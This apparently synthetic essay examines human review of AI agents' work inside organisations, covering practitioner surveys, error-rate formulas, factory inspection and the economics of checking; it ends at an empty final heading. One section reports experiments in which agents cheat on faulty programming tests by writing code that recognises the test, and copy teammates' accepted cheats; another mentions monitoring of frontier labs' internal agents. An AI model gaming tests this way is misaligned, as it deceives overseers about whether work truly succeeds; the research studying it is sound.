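# Human review as a reason to tolerate errors from AI agents used inside organisations

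## Why organisations put error-prone agents to work on internal tasks first

An AI agent is a system built on a language model that uses tools to carry out multi-step tasks. It might search a company's files, run a program, read the result and then draft a reply or change a record, and it can go wrong at any of these steps. Many organisations that would hesitate to let an agent deal with customers alone already use one among their own staff. In this arrangement, called internal deployment, staff use the agent for the organisation's own work before, or instead of, offering it to customers. Internal deployment usually comes with human review, in which a person checks the agent's output or proposed action and can correct or reject it.

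Engineering alerts are a typical case. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that responds to alerts from PagerDuty, a service that notifies the engineer on call when a computer system fails. The agent works inside an organisation, where engineers can take over from it. In a more restricted case from the same study, an agent analyses the failing systems and suggests what to do, but does not touch the live system. An engineer decides what to execute, and loses some time if the agent's diagnosis is wrong. A wrong diagnosis from a customer-facing agent would reach someone outside the company who probably could not tell that it was wrong.

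### What teams with working agents report

Between July and October 2025, Pan and colleagues surveyed people who build agents, recruiting them through conferences, online courses and professional networks. They received 306 valid responses and drew their main results from the 86 that concerned a system in production or in a pilot. They also interviewed 20 teams about how they design, test and run their agents. Every survey question was optional, so results often rest on well under 86 answers.

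| Deployed agents in the survey | Share | Number of answers |
|---|---|---|
| Employees are the main users | 52% | 67 |
| The agent runs at most ten steps before a person steps in | 68% | 60 |
| The agent runs fewer than five steps before a person steps in | 47% | 60 |
| People check outputs as part of evaluation | 74% | 31 |
| Another language model scores outputs as part of evaluation | 52% | 31 |

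The short runs seem to be deliberate. Prototypes and research systems in the same survey ran longer without human intervention, and interviewees said they limited the number of steps on purpose.

The 74% is easier to misread. It shows only that 23 of 31 teams use human checking somewhere. In their abstract, Pan and colleagues describe these teams as depending "primarily" on human evaluation, but respondents could tick several methods, and the question covered testing during development as well as checks on live output. The plain-language summary of *Measuring Agents in Production* for ICML, a machine learning conference, goes further and describes teams that "ensure a human reviews the work". Some of the interviewed teams have experts read only some responses. They use a second language model to score each response, send the doubtful ones to an expert and accept the confident ones automatically,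 apart from a sample (5%, for example) that experts also read.

Organisations use agents that need this much supervision mostly because they still save time. Among teams with deployed agents, 80% named higher productivity as a reason for building one and 72% named fewer hours of human work. Interviewees said that even agents that take minutes over a task are ten times faster than people. Response time matters less, since two thirds of the systems may take minutes or longer to respond, and 15 of the 20 interviewed teams could run theirs in the background. A person therefore often has time to read the result before anyone acts on it.

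Reliability remained the main difficulty. When ranking their problems, 38% of respondents put core technical performance first, which includes reliability, and 17% put compliance first. So agents that their builders consider unreliable are in daily use. In the first version of the paper, from December 2025, Pan and colleagues explained that organisations "tolerate higher error rates by maintaining human oversight". In the revised version of January 2026, they write that practitioners deploy agents internally first to reduce reliability and security risks, because errors there have less serious consequences and human oversight is more available.

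The earlier wording describes tolerating mistakes in exchange for oversight, while the later wording describes choosing a place to start, with oversight as only part of its appeal. Few of the teams could have put numbers on such an exchange. Fifteen of the 20 had no benchmark, meaning a set of tasks with known correct answers, and relied on user feedback, live monitoring and comparisons between versions. Without such a set, it is hard to know the agent error rate, which is the share of outputs that are wrong before anyone checks them. It is harder still to set an error tolerance, the highest share of outputs still wrong in use that the organisation will accept for a given kind of work.

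The sample also limits what the study can support. The researchers started with large technology companies in their own professional network and worked outwards, and they expect the survey to lean towards their networks too. Most of the interviewed teams were in the Americas. The main results deliberately exclude systems that never reached a pilot, so a team that gave up before then because its reviewers missed too much would not appear. Only five of the 20 systems covered in the interviews served internal users, which is a small base for explaining why organisations start internally.

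Pan and colleagues also did not measure how many errors the reviewers caught. How many errors get through depends on this catch rate as well as on how often the agent is wrong, so their results show that organisations rely on review but not how far that reliance is justified. Other research provides little evidence on this question. According to *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), most work on oversight is either conceptual or consists of controlled studies with mostly artificial checking tasks, and researchers are only beginning to study how people oversee AI in real workplaces.

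### Cheap mistakes and available reviewers

Practitioners group together two advantages of internal work: mistakes do little damage, and people can review the output. These advantages often occur together, but they protect an organisation in different ways. The first depends on the task itself. If an agent files an internal ticket under the wrong heading, the damage is small whether or not anyone notices. Review protects the organisation only if the reviewer looks at the output, recognises the mistake and corrects it in time.

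Review can therefore fail unnoticed while mistakes do little harm. Suppose an engineer accepts an agent's wrong diagnosis of a test server without really reading it. The mistake wastes an hour and does no other harm. A team could work like this for months without learning that its review had stopped working, because no failure would be serious enough to prompt an inquiry. This becomes dangerous if managers take the absence of serious failures as evidence that reviewers catch errors, and give the same agent and reviewers more important work.

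An internal agent's mistakes can do serious harm even when a reviewer is present. An agent with write access to a live database can cause an outage for every customer, and of the 29 deployed systems for which Pan and colleagues had an answer, 69% retrieve confidential or sensitive data. Many teams therefore design the system to limit the harm a mistake can do. Six of the interviewed teams gave their agents read-only access, and three confined them to a sandbox, an isolated environment where mistakes do not affect live systems. These limits work without a reviewer, so it is hard to say how much of a deployment's good record is due to review.

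*Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (2026) reports a field experiment at Alibaba, the Chinese e-commerce company, in which human staff could take over customer service chats from an AI agent. Service quality held up when staff took over after a technical problem the agent could not handle. Takeovers were less effective when the customer had already expressed frustration or dissatisfaction, and their success depended in large part on timing. Plausibly, the error had already done the customer some harm by then, and a correct answer from a person could not undo it.

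*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) reports a more recent survey, from August and September 2026, of 203 users of coding agents, which write and change software. Of these users, 52% said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents produced. Half required additional human review for high-risk changes, and 63% required approval or a warning before risky actions. But 69% agreed that line-by-line review could not keep up with the amount of code.

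People who supervise a coding agent have more to check than its code. While it works, the agent may ask permission to run a command, open a file or connect to an outside service, and the effects may leave no trace in the finished code. Wu and colleagues asked about seven types of action, and 64% of respondents often approved at least one of them without close review. The share was 61% among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code and 67% among the others, a difference that is not statistically significant. Respondents who gave their agents more autonomy, which people tend to do as they gain experience, also approved more without looking closely.

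Sixty-five respondents worked on safety-critical systems, where a failure could cause physical, medical or operational harm. For six of the seven types of action, they reported approving without close review more often than the other respondents did. This result bears most directly on the two protections, because agents got permission without a proper check even though a person was at hand and mistakes could do serious harm.

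The survey relies on people's accounts of their own habits, not on observation of their work. Wu and colleagues recruited through social media, referrals and a paid survey platform, kept 203 of 583 submissions after removing careless, duplicate and otherwise invalid ones, and do not present the sample as representative. About a third of the respondents were freelance or independent developers with no employer to set the rules. The survey describes more recent practice, but it cannot show a trend since 2025, because Pan and colleagues asked teams how they had designed a system, while Wu and colleagues asked individuals what they do.

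### Ordinary employers

Starting with internal work is common but not universal. In late 2025 LangChain, which makes tools for building agents, collected 1,340 survey responses for its *State of Agent Engineering*. Customer service was the most common main use of agents, at 26.5%, while 18% named automating internal work. Among organisations with more than 10,000 employees, internal productivity came first at 26.8%, ahead of customer service at 24.7%. This may be because large organisations have more internal work to automate and more to lose from public mistakes, though the survey did not test that explanation.

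Dynatrace (2026), a vendor of monitoring software, reports that people verify 69% of agents' decisions. It also found that 33% of organisations used agents only for internal purposes, 18% only for external purposes and 50% for both. Dynatrace and LangChain both sell to firms that build agents, and 63% of LangChain's respondents worked in technology, so neither survey is strong evidence about the average employer.

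The best available data on how widely businesses check AI output come from the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which commissioned telephone interviews with 3,500 businesses in spring 2025 and weighted the answers by size and sector. According to DSIT's *AI Adoption Research* (2026), 16% of businesses used AI. Of those, 84% reported at least some human input or checking of what it produced, 67% a significant amount and 2% none. Checking is therefore normal well beyond the groups that the Berkeley researchers could reach. But only 7% of the businesses with AI used agents, and 85% used it to process or generate text, so most of this checking is probably someone reading a draft before sending it.

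For *Agentic AI in Industry*, Alvanakis Apostolou, Bosch and Holmström Olsson (2026) interviewed 16 practitioners at 12 companies about software development. Seven of the companies used AI mainly as an assistant to individual developers. Four had given agents bounded tasks, such as writing documentation, reviewing code or analysing faults, and one ran several agents in a single workflow. All four companies with bounded tasks required a person to at least verify the result, and one of them, in a safety-regulated field, required two people for code review. The practitioners trusted human review more than any automatic test, because tests can show that code runs but cannot fully establish that it does what someone wanted. They also described human review as a bottleneck that gets worse as agents produce more.

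### AI developers that use their own models

Companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI also deploy agents internally, on a much larger scale, to build better AI. Writers on AI safety often use "internal deployment" to mean an AI company's own use of its most capable models. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha et al., 2026) collects what the companies have disclosed. Anthropic's model Claude writes more than 90% of the code that the company adds to its codebase, and in August 2026 about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering there at any one time. OpenAI's research organisation gets 5.7 workdays of effort from agents for every workday of human labour.

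People read very little of this activity. At Anthropic, automated monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts of agent sessions a week, and human staff review about 50 of them. From these figures, Pistillo and colleagues estimate that people look at no more than 0.0001% of the activity. They also estimate that between 0.001% and 0.01% of OpenAI's internal coding sessions go forward for review.

These numbers are not comparable to the 52% of developers who carefully review most of their agents' code. The monitors look for harmful or undesirable behaviour, and Pistillo and colleagues acknowledge that public data mainly covers this kind of monitoring. The figures exclude checks by engineers who read a change for ordinary bugs before accepting it, so they don't show the review rate for ordinary mistakes at these companies.

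The reasons for starting internally also apply less well to AI developers. At most employers, an internal agent's mistake ends up in a ticket or a draft, but at an AI developer it may end up in the code that trains the next model or tests whether that model is safe. Pistillo and colleagues consider internal deployment the riskiest setting because they fear agents that pursue goals their developers did not intend, but an ordinary bug could also get into that code. AI developers employ some of the most qualified reviewers in the world, but the delay from waiting for them is unusually clear. Anthropic reports that Claude sessions spend around 80% of their time idle until a person responds.

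## How review changes the share of errors that gets through

A short formula gives the share of mistakes that survive review. Let p be the agent error rate and d the catch rate, which is the share of wrong outputs shown to a reviewer that the reviewer detects and puts right. If a person checks every output, a share d of the errors disappears and a share 1 − d remains. The escaped error rate, meaning the share of all outputs that are still wrong when someone uses them, is therefore:

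escaped error rate = p(1 − d)

Suppose an agent codes 1,000 invoices a week, assigning each one to a supplier and an expense category in a company's books. It codes 100 of them wrongly, an agent error rate of 10%. Reviewers check all 1,000 and correct 80 of the 100 errors, a catch rate of 80%. The other 20 go into the books, so the escaped error rate is 2%. These numbers are invented, but researchers have measured catch rates close to 80% among factory inspectors.

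An organisation can rearrange the formula to find the highest error rate it can accept from an agent. If its error tolerance is t, then p can be as high as t/(1 − d). With a tolerance of 2%, the agent may be wrong 2% of the time if there is no review, 4% if reviewers catch 50% of its errors, 10% if they catch 80%, and 40% if they catch 95%. The limit climbs steeply at high catch rates, so it is risky to rely on very good reviewers. A manager who believes the catch rate is 95% when it is really 90% will get twice as many escaped errors as expected.

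### When a better agent gives a worse result

Suppose the company switches to an agent that makes half as many errors, and the catch rate falls to 50%. The new agent codes 50 invoices wrongly, reviewers correct 25, and 25 get through. The escaped error rate is now 2.5%, compared with 2% with the old agent. To get the rate below 2%, reviewers would have to catch more than 60% of the new agent's errors.

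A catch rate can fall even if reviewers are as good as ever. Of the old agent's 100 errors a week, reviewers caught 80 and missed 20. The 50 errors that the new agent no longer makes may all be conspicuous ones that reviewers would have caught anyway. It would then still make the 20 that they miss, along with 30 that they catch. The catch rate would drop from 80% to 60%, but 20 errors would still get through. Reviewers would make 50 fewer corrections a week, and the company's books would be no more accurate.

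This effect alone cannot make the result worse, because removing some errors does not make the rest harder to catch. Something else must have changed for the catch rate to fall as far as 50%. Reviewers may be missing errors that they used to catch, perhaps because they now expect fewer. Or the new agent may make errors that the old one did not and that are harder to see. The company cannot distinguish between these explanations from the overall catch rate. It would have to compare how often reviewers caught the same kinds of error before and after the switch.

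### The precedent of factory inspection

Manufacturers have dealt with a version of this problem for a century. In the 1920s, engineers in the Bell telephone system developed acceptance sampling, in which an inspector checks a random sample from a batch to decide whether to accept the rest unchecked. Dodge and Romig (1929), in *A Method of Sampling Inspection*, presented it as a way to protect the buyer with as little inspection as possible. In the version that Dodge and Romig (1941) describe in *Single Sampling and Double Sampling Inspection Tables*, a batch passes if its sample contains no more than a set number of defects. If the sample contains more, inspectors check the whole batch and correct or replace every defective piece.

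The share of pieces that are still defective after this process is the average outgoing quality. NIST's *Choosing a Sampling Plan with a given OC Curve*, from the handbook of the US standards agency, gives it as:

average outgoing quality = P × p × (N − n)/N

Here p is the share of pieces that are defective before inspection, P is the chance that a batch passes on its sample, N is the batch size and n is the sample size. In NIST's example, each batch has 10,000 pieces and passes if a sample of 52 contains at most three defects.

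| Defective before inspection | Chance that the batch passes | Defective after inspection, on average | Pieces inspected per batch, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99.8% | 1.0% | 70 |
| 3% | 93.0% | 2.8% | 753 |
| 6% | 62.0% | 3.7% | 3,836 |
| 12% | 11.5% | 1.4% | 8,854 |

A factory that cut its defects from 12% to 6% would ship more defective pieces than before, because far more batches would pass the sample check and go out without a full inspection. This would happen even if its inspectors were as careful as ever. The 3.7% figure is also the highest average share of defects that this plan can let through, however bad the incoming batches are. Engineers call this maximum the average outgoing quality limit, and Dodge and Romig designed some of their tables to guarantee a chosen value of it.

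The guarantee assumes, as Dodge and Romig state, that inspection never overlooks a defect. Suppose the inspectors in NIST's example caught only 80% of defects. A factory whose pieces were 30% defective would then inspect nearly every batch in full and still ship about 6% defective. With imperfect inspectors the limit disappears, and the share of defects shipped eventually rises with the share produced. The same is true of errors in an organisation that relies on people to check an agent's work.

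In practice, inspectors miss many defects. Judi See's *Visual Inspection Reliability for Precision Manufactured Parts* reports an experiment in which 82 inspectors from the US nuclear weapons complex examined 140 parts for eight types of defect. They rejected 85% of the defective parts, not much better than the industry average of 80% that See cites, and 35% of the acceptable ones, an unusually high share. *The Role of Visual Inspection in the 21st Century*, a review by See, Drury and colleagues, reports error rates of 20% to 30% for most inspection tasks, and says studies of one common test for surface flaws found detection rates of around 50%. When defects are as rare as one in a million, human detection becomes ineffective, and manufacturers instead look for signs that the process has drifted.

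Looking for a crease in a piece of foil is a different task from reading an agent's work, so these figures do not predict how well people review AI output. They still make it hard to assume a catch rate near 100% without measuring it, because See's inspectors did this kind of inspection routinely and knew they were taking part in a test.

### Partial review, spoiled work and long tasks

Many organisations check only part of an agent's output. Let r be the review rate, the share of outputs that a person checks before use. If reviewers choose outputs at random, they see only a share r of the errors, and the escaped error rate becomes p(1 − rd). If they review half of the invoices, they see 50 errors and correct 40, so 60 escape, and 50 would escape even if reviewers caught every error they saw.

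Reviewers catch more errors if they know where to look. If the half of the outputs they check contains 90 of the 100 errors, they correct 72 and 28 escape. When review is selective, r in the formula must be the share of errors that reach a reviewer, which can be much higher or lower than the share of outputs that do.

In *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI*, Chohlas-Wood (2026) simulates a process in which some errors never reach a reviewer. SNAP is the US programme that helps low-income households buy food. From October 2027, states whose payment errors reach 6% of benefits will have to pay part of the cost of those benefits, so federal law in effect gives them an error tolerance. The errors come from ordinary casework and from what applicants report, and the AI flags possible errors for a person to check before the state pays. Chohlas-Wood assumed that the AI would flag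 80% of the errors visible in a case file and that reviewers would correct 80% of the real errors it flagged. Together, the two stages remove at most 64% of the visible errors on average.

Reviewing AI flags removes none of the errors that leave no trace in the file, such as income from a job the applicant never mentioned. Of the 27 jurisdictions that started at or above the 6% limit, reviewing AI flags alone brought 19 below it. Massachusetts stayed above the limit even after reviewers checked every flag. When reviewers also searched unflagged cases, starting with those a statistical model rated as risky, 26 of the 27 fell below 6%. These results depend on assumed detection and correction rates, and on a judgement about which errors the AI could detect. When Chohlas-Wood varied that judgement, the number of jurisdictions that reviewing flags alone could bring below the limit ranged from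 14 to 27.

Reviewers can also turn a correct output into a wrong one. If they check everything and spoil a share f of the correct outputs, the escaped error rate is p(1 − d) + (1 − p)f. If the invoice reviewers spoil 1% of the 900 correct entries, they add 9 errors to the 20 they miss, and the escaped error rate rises from 2% to 2.9%. If they check only a random share r of the outputs, the rate is p(1 − rd) + (1 − p)rf.

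Spoiling matters more as agents improve, because reviewers see more correct work and have fewer errors to fix. If agents get 10% of entries wrong and reviewers catch 80% of those errors, review reduces the number of errors in the books unless reviewers spoil more than 8.9% of the correct entries. If agents get 1% wrong and the catch rate stays the same, that limit falls to about 0.8%.

A false alarm does not always ruin correct work. When See's inspectors rejected good parts, the parts became scrap. If the invoice reviewers questioned correct entries at the same rate, they would question 315 a week, but the main loss would be their time. A false alarm would put an error in the books only if the reviewer then replaced a correct code with a wrong one.

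The more steps an agent takes, the more likely it is to make an error that ruins the result. If each step has a chance q of such an error and the agent never repairs its errors, a task of n steps ends wrongly with probability 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ. At 1% per step, that is 9.6% for ten steps, which is nearly the error rate of the invoice agent, and 39.5% for fifty. If review catches 80% of wrong results and the tolerance is 2%, the agent can make such an error on about 1% of steps in a ten-step task but only about 0.2% in a fifty-step task. This is one reason to keep runs short, as most of the teams that Pan and colleagues surveyed did.

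Agents sometimes repair their errors, which would make the true figure lower. But in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) found many cases in which agents could have repaired an error but did not. They studied 95 failed runs by teams of agents, and had a language model read each log and mark where the fatal error began. The typical fatal error occurred 18% of the way through the run. In 72% of the runs, something in the log contradicted the error before the run failed, but in 88% of those runs no agent acted on the contradiction. Some agents noticed that they were stuck in a loop and changed their next action, but kept the false belief that had caused the loop.

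Wang and colleagues looked only at failures, so their results do not show how often agents recover. The annotations also came from a model, although in 59% of the runs that people had already labelled, it placed the start of the error within one step of the point they had marked as decisive. If the pattern holds more widely, a reviewer who reads only the finished result may struggle to spot the error, because much of that result may follow correctly from one false assumption near the beginning. The model judged that human review could have reached the error in only about a third of the runs.

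### What an average catch rate hides

A single catch rate combines errors that are easy to see with errors that are nearly invisible. *Visual Inspection Reliability Study*, See's 2014 briefing on the nuclear parts experiment, gave preliminary accuracy figures that ranged from about 10% to 90% depending on the type of defect. A team that catches 80% of errors on average could likewise be missing almost every error of one kind.

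This matters most when that kind of error is also the most expensive. Suppose that 99 of the invoice agent's 100 errors put an expense in the wrong category, and each costs $20 to fix later. The other error sends $50,000 to the wrong supplier, and the company cannot recover it. If reviewers catch the wrong payment and 79 of the wrong categories, the 20 escaped errors cost $400. If they catch 80 wrong categories and miss the payment, the 20 escaped errors cost $50,380. The catch rate is 80% and the escaped error rate is 2% in both cases.

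To account for this, an organisation can estimate the error rate p, the catch rate d and the cost c of one escaped error for each kind of error. The expected loss per output is then the sum of p(1 − d)c over all kinds of error. The SNAP error rate partly does this because it is measured in dollars rather than cases, but a dollar withheld from a hungry family counts the same as a dollar overpaid.

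Expected loss is still an average, so a rare disaster may hardly affect it. If one invoice in ten million could bankrupt the company, the estimate would depend almost entirely on a probability that nobody had been able to measure. Setting a separate, much lower tolerance for irreversible errors is more sensible. Dodge and Romig made a similar exception in 1941, noting that sampling might not suit characteristics vital to how a product works if inspectors could check every piece.

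Averages also show little about how errors bunch together. If the 20 escaped errors a week were independent of one another, the number would stay between about 11 and 29 in 19 weeks out of 20. But an agent that misreads a supplier's new invoice layout will probably misread every invoice from that supplier. It might make no errors for four weeks and 500 in the fifth. At the same catch rate, 100 of those would escape. The average would still be 20 a week, but the accounts department would get all 100 in one week.

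Bunching can also raise the average number of errors that escape, if reviewers catch a smaller share when there are more to correct. Suppose the agent alternates between weeks with 50 errors, of which reviewers catch 90%, and weeks with 150, of which they catch 70%. A manager who averages the weekly figures gets 100 errors and a catch rate of 80%, and so expects 20 errors to escape each week. In fact, 5 escape in a good week and 45 in a bad one, an average of 25. The overall catch rate is 75%, because three quarters of the errors occur in the bad weeks.

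Adding a second reviewer has the same weakness. If each reviewer catches 80 of 100 errors and their misses are unrelated, the second will catch 16 of the 20 errors that the first missed, and 4 will get through. If both miss the same errors for the same reasons, all 20 will get through. In a study by See, inspectors rechecked parts that an earlier inspector had judged with low or medium confidence. This was not an effective or efficient way to improve accuracy. The second check would not have covered any defect that the first inspector had confidently missed.

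### Errors that spread from one agent to another

These formulas all assume that the agent error rate stays the same regardless of what happened to earlier outputs. That may be false when agents can read one another's work. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents, most of them running on the same OpenAI model. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test that correct code would always fail. The instructions forbade cheating, such as writing code that recognises the test and returns the answer needed to pass it. An honest agent could submit correct code that failed the test, or report the fault.

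When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Other agents worked in teams that shared a record of earlier submissions. Of those that saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

No person accepted any of this work. In most of the experiments, a program accepted code if it passed the visible tests, so it accepted cheats and rejected correct code. In one experiment, an AI reviewer read the submissions and approved only 1 of 172 cheats. Even so, 59 of the 172 agents that then saw the cheat cheated too, although it was nearly always marked as rejected. In networks of 256 agents that Vaid also built, where nothing was labelled, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

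The experiments therefore do not test whether human approval spreads errors, and cheating spread without it. They do suggest that when a reviewer corrects an error, the correction keeps it out of use, but other agents may still copy the rejected version if they can read it. Early correction helped more. When an honest agent posted a warning about an unlabelled cheat, 20% of agents cheated, compared with 82% when the same warning came after the cheat was already marked as accepted in the record.

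How far this applies to ordinary mistakes is uncertain. Vaid studied forbidden shortcuts on problems where honest work could not pass, so agents had a reason to copy the shortcuts that they would not have for most mistakes. The results also varied between models and tasks. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat, and none of the agents in the large networks cheated when they moved on to a second problem.

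Even without a motive, an invoice agent that looks up past entries to decide how to code new ones could repeat an error because it is in the books. Suppose each escaped error leads to one further wrong entry the following week, and reviewers catch the copies at the usual rate. The original agent's error rate would settle at 12.5% instead of 10%, and its escaped error rate at 2.5% instead of 2%. Half of the newer agent's errors get through, so it would have more mistakes to copy relative to the ones it made itself. Its error rate would double from 5% to 10%, and its escaped error rate from 2.5% to 5%.

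## How much checking pays, and why better agents weaken the reason to check

The arithmetic so far uses a fixed catch rate, but reviewers partly choose it, because they can find more errors by reading for longer. How long it makes sense to read depends on the value of their time, how much damage a missed error does and how often the agent is wrong. It also depends on who bears the damage. Freelancers who check an agent's figures for their own tax returns spend their own time and suffer from any errors they miss. Employees who check the same figures for a company also do the work of checking, but most of the harm from a missed error falls on someone else.

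### Checking as a search

The freelancer's case is simpler, because one person weighs all the costs. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, treats checking in this case as a search for something that may not be there, using mathematics that B. O. Koopman set out for the US Navy in the 1940s. Suppose an agent's draft contains an error with probability p, and a reviewer needs κ (kappa) minutes on average to find an error that is there. If the reviewer looks steadily, with no clue to where the error is, the chance of finding it within V minutes is:

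d = 1 − exp(−V/κ)

If κ is 5 minutes, the catch rate is 63% after five minutes of review, 86% after ten and 95% after fifteen. In each further five minutes, the reviewer finds 63% of the errors missed so far, so each five minutes adds less than the last.

An error that the reviewer finds takes R minutes to repair. One that gets through costs c minutes later, when somebody has to undo its effects. Leaving aside the time spent instructing the agent and waiting for it, the average cost of a draft in minutes is:

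V + p[dR + (1 − d)c]

Each error caught saves c − R minutes. After V minutes of checking, a little more checking saves p(c − R)exp(−V/κ)/κ minutes for every minute spent, and the reviewer should continue for as long as that figure is above one. It is highest at the very start, when V is zero. If it is below one even then, the reviewer should not check at all. Checking therefore pays only when the agent error rate is above a threshold:

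p* = κ/(c − R)

When the agent error rate p is above the threshold p*, the best checking time is κ ln(p/p*). Substituting that time into the catch rate formula gives an escaped error rate of exactly p*, however high p is.

Lijo's main example has κ = 5, R = 10 and c = 600, so that a missed error takes ten hours to put right. The threshold is 5/590, or about 0.85%. The formulas then give these results:

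| Agent error rate | Best checking time per draft | Catch rate | Escaped error rate | Net time saved by checking, per draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 12.3 minutes | 92% | 0.85% | 41.7 minutes |
| 5% | 8.9 minutes | 83% | 0.85% | 15.6 minutes |
| 2% | 4.3 minutes | 58% | 0.85% | 2.5 minutes |
| 1% | 0.8 minutes | 15% | 0.85% | 4 seconds |
| 0.5% | none | 0% | 0.5% | none |

When the agent's error rate falls from 10% to 1%, the work gets faster, but no fewer errors remain after review. The catch rate falls from 92% to 15%, although the reviewer has not become careless or less skilled. This suggests another possible reason why the invoice company's catch rate fell when it bought a better agent. Its reviewers may have reasonably decided to spend less time on each invoice.

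The last column falls much faster than the error rate. At a 10% error rate, a reviewer who skips the check loses most of an hour per draft on average. At 1%, skipping it makes almost no difference, so a reviewer who is slightly tired or slightly too optimistic about the agent will stop checking.

Overestimating an agent's reliability wastes time when the agent is still often wrong. Suppose the agent's error rate is 10% but the reviewer believes it is 1%, and so checks each draft for less than a minute instead of twelve. Shorter checks and fewer repairs save 12.3 minutes per draft, which a timesheet would record as a productivity gain. But 8.5% of drafts now go out with an error instead of 0.85%, which adds an average of 45.8 minutes per draft later on. The net loss is 33.5 minutes per draft.

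A reviewer who underestimates the error rate by a factor of m loses κ(m − 1 − ln m) minutes per draft, as long as they still do some checking. The same formula applies, with m below 1, to a reviewer who overestimates it. Someone who thinks the agent is wrong ten times as often as it is loses only 7 minutes per draft, spent on unnecessary checks, so erring on the side of distrust loses less time than erring on the side of trust.

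Deciding when it is safe to stop checking also takes many checks. To be 95% confident that the agent's error rate is below 0.85%, a reviewer has to audit 352 drafts of the same kind and find no errors. If the reviewer finds even one, more drafts have to be audited to reach the same confidence.

### Where the model breaks down

Lijo assumes that a draft contains at most one error that matters, that a repaired draft is sound, and that the reviewer decides in advance how long to look. Lijo also assumes that the reviewer raises no false alarms and minimises the total cost, including any part that falls on other people.

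The constant escaped error rate is the result most sensitive to the model's assumptions. If the reviewer stops at the first error found instead of using the full time, the escaped error rate is 0.60% when the agent is wrong 30% of the time and 0.84% when it is wrong 2% of the time, so slightly more errors escape with the better agent. Lijo also tried other curves for how detection improves with time, and the escaped error rate varied under those too. The result about optimism is less sensitive. Whatever the shape of the curve, a reviewer who overrates the agent never checks for longer and never lets fewer errors through than one who knows the true rate.

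The rate of escaped errors does not stay constant as agents improve if a partial check is worthless. Suppose a check takes 27 minutes, finds every error if completed and finds nothing if abandoned halfway. If each missed error wastes 600 minutes, and we ignore the time spent on repairs, the check is worthwhile when the agent's error rate is above 4.5%. An agent that is wrong 5% of the time gets a full check, so no errors escape. A better agent that is wrong 4% of the time gets no check, so all of its errors escape, and anyone who sees only the output will find that it got worse. The reviewer is still right to skip the check, because the expected loss is 4% of 600 minutes, or 24 minutes, which is less than the check would take.

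Changes in κ may matter more in practice. If a new agent halves its error rate from 10% to 5% by eliminating the obvious mistakes, the remaining errors probably take longer to find. If κ rises from 5 minutes to 10, the threshold doubles to 1.7%, and so does the escaped error rate, even though the reviewer still spends nearly 11 minutes on each draft. Making output easier to check has the opposite effect. With the original agent and a κ of 2.5 minutes, perhaps because each figure links to its source, the best checking time falls from 12.3 minutes to 7.9 and the escaped error rate halves. Reading cannot catch errors that leave no trace in the draft or its sources, like the undisclosed incomes in the SNAP simulation.

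### How review time limits the gain

Professional work often takes much longer than five minutes to check. In *GDPval*, a study for OpenAI, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) tested AI models on tasks from 44 occupations. For the 220 published tasks, experts reported needing 404 minutes on average to do the work, and other experts took 109 minutes on average to assess a finished piece. OpenAI's GPT-5 model took about four and a half minutes to do a task, roughly 90 times faster than the experts.

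Patwardhan and colleagues then calculated what would happen if an expert reviewed every output and redid the task from scratch if it was not good enough. Graders preferred GPT-5's work to the human expert's 39% of the time. If only those outputs count as good enough, the average task takes 4.5 minutes for the model, 109 for review and 0.61 × 404 for redoing the work, or about 360 minutes in total. The expert works 1.12 times as fast as without the model, compared with 90 times if only the model's time is counted. If the expert keeps asking for new attempts until one is good enough, the speedup rises from 1.12 to 1.39 times. The older model GPT-4o won only 12.5% of comparisons, and an expert who tried it once per task would have worked more slowly than without it.

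GPT-5 dates from 2025, and a newer model would win more often. But if the expert reviews everything, generation and review would still take 113.5 minutes even with a perfect model, which, as Lijo points out, caps the gain at 3.6 times. In the GPT-5 calculation, review takes 30% of the total time. That share would rise to 71% if a model's work were good enough 90% of the time, and to 96% with a perfect model. With a very good agent, almost all the time a manager could still save is in review.

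The review also becomes harder to justify as the agent makes fewer errors. Suppose the 109 minutes of review catch every error. If the agent is wrong 20% of the time, the review is worthwhile when a missed error wastes at least nine hours more than a repaired one. If the agent is wrong 1% of the time, the difference has to be at least 182 hours.

The 109 minutes are an imperfect measure of review time at work. They come from the first time each expert graded a task, and an employee who set the task could probably judge the result faster. Patwardhan and colleagues also left out the time that organisations already spend reviewing human work. But they assumed that review catches every unsatisfactory output, and they did not count the cost of catastrophic mistakes. In their study, experts rated about 3% of GPT-5's failures as catastrophic, meaning harmful or dangerously wrong.

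### When somebody else pays for the mistake

Most reviewers inside organisations are in the employee's position. Suppose a missed error takes 600 minutes to undo, but the reviewer expects to spend only 60 of them because colleagues will do the rest. The reviewer's threshold is then 5/(60 − 10), or 10%, while the company's is still 0.85%. If the agent is wrong 10% of the time, the company wants 12 minutes of checking per draft, but the reviewer has no selfish reason to do any. This conflict lasts as the agent improves, until the error rate falls below 0.85% and the company no longer wants the checks either.

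Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, study this gap in a more general model, in which workers choose whether to give a task to an AI and how hard to check the result. They show that two workers with almost the same ability to spot errors may make opposite choices, with one checking the AI's work and the other passing it on unread. The employer can end up with worse work than before it introduced AI, even when every worker acts rationally and judges the AI's reliability correctly.

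An employer could insist that people check an AI agent's work if it could see whether they did, but it usually sees only the result. *Comparing Zealous and Restrained AI Recommendations in a Real-World Human-AI Collaboration Task* (2024) describes an experiment in which annotators paid a flat hourly rate corrected video labels that an AI had drafted well. The researchers rejected the work of one experienced annotator who had submitted most of the poor labels. They could not tell whether others had also stopped trying, because an annotator who agrees with a good draft submits the same labels as one who has not looked at it.

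### Paying for accuracy

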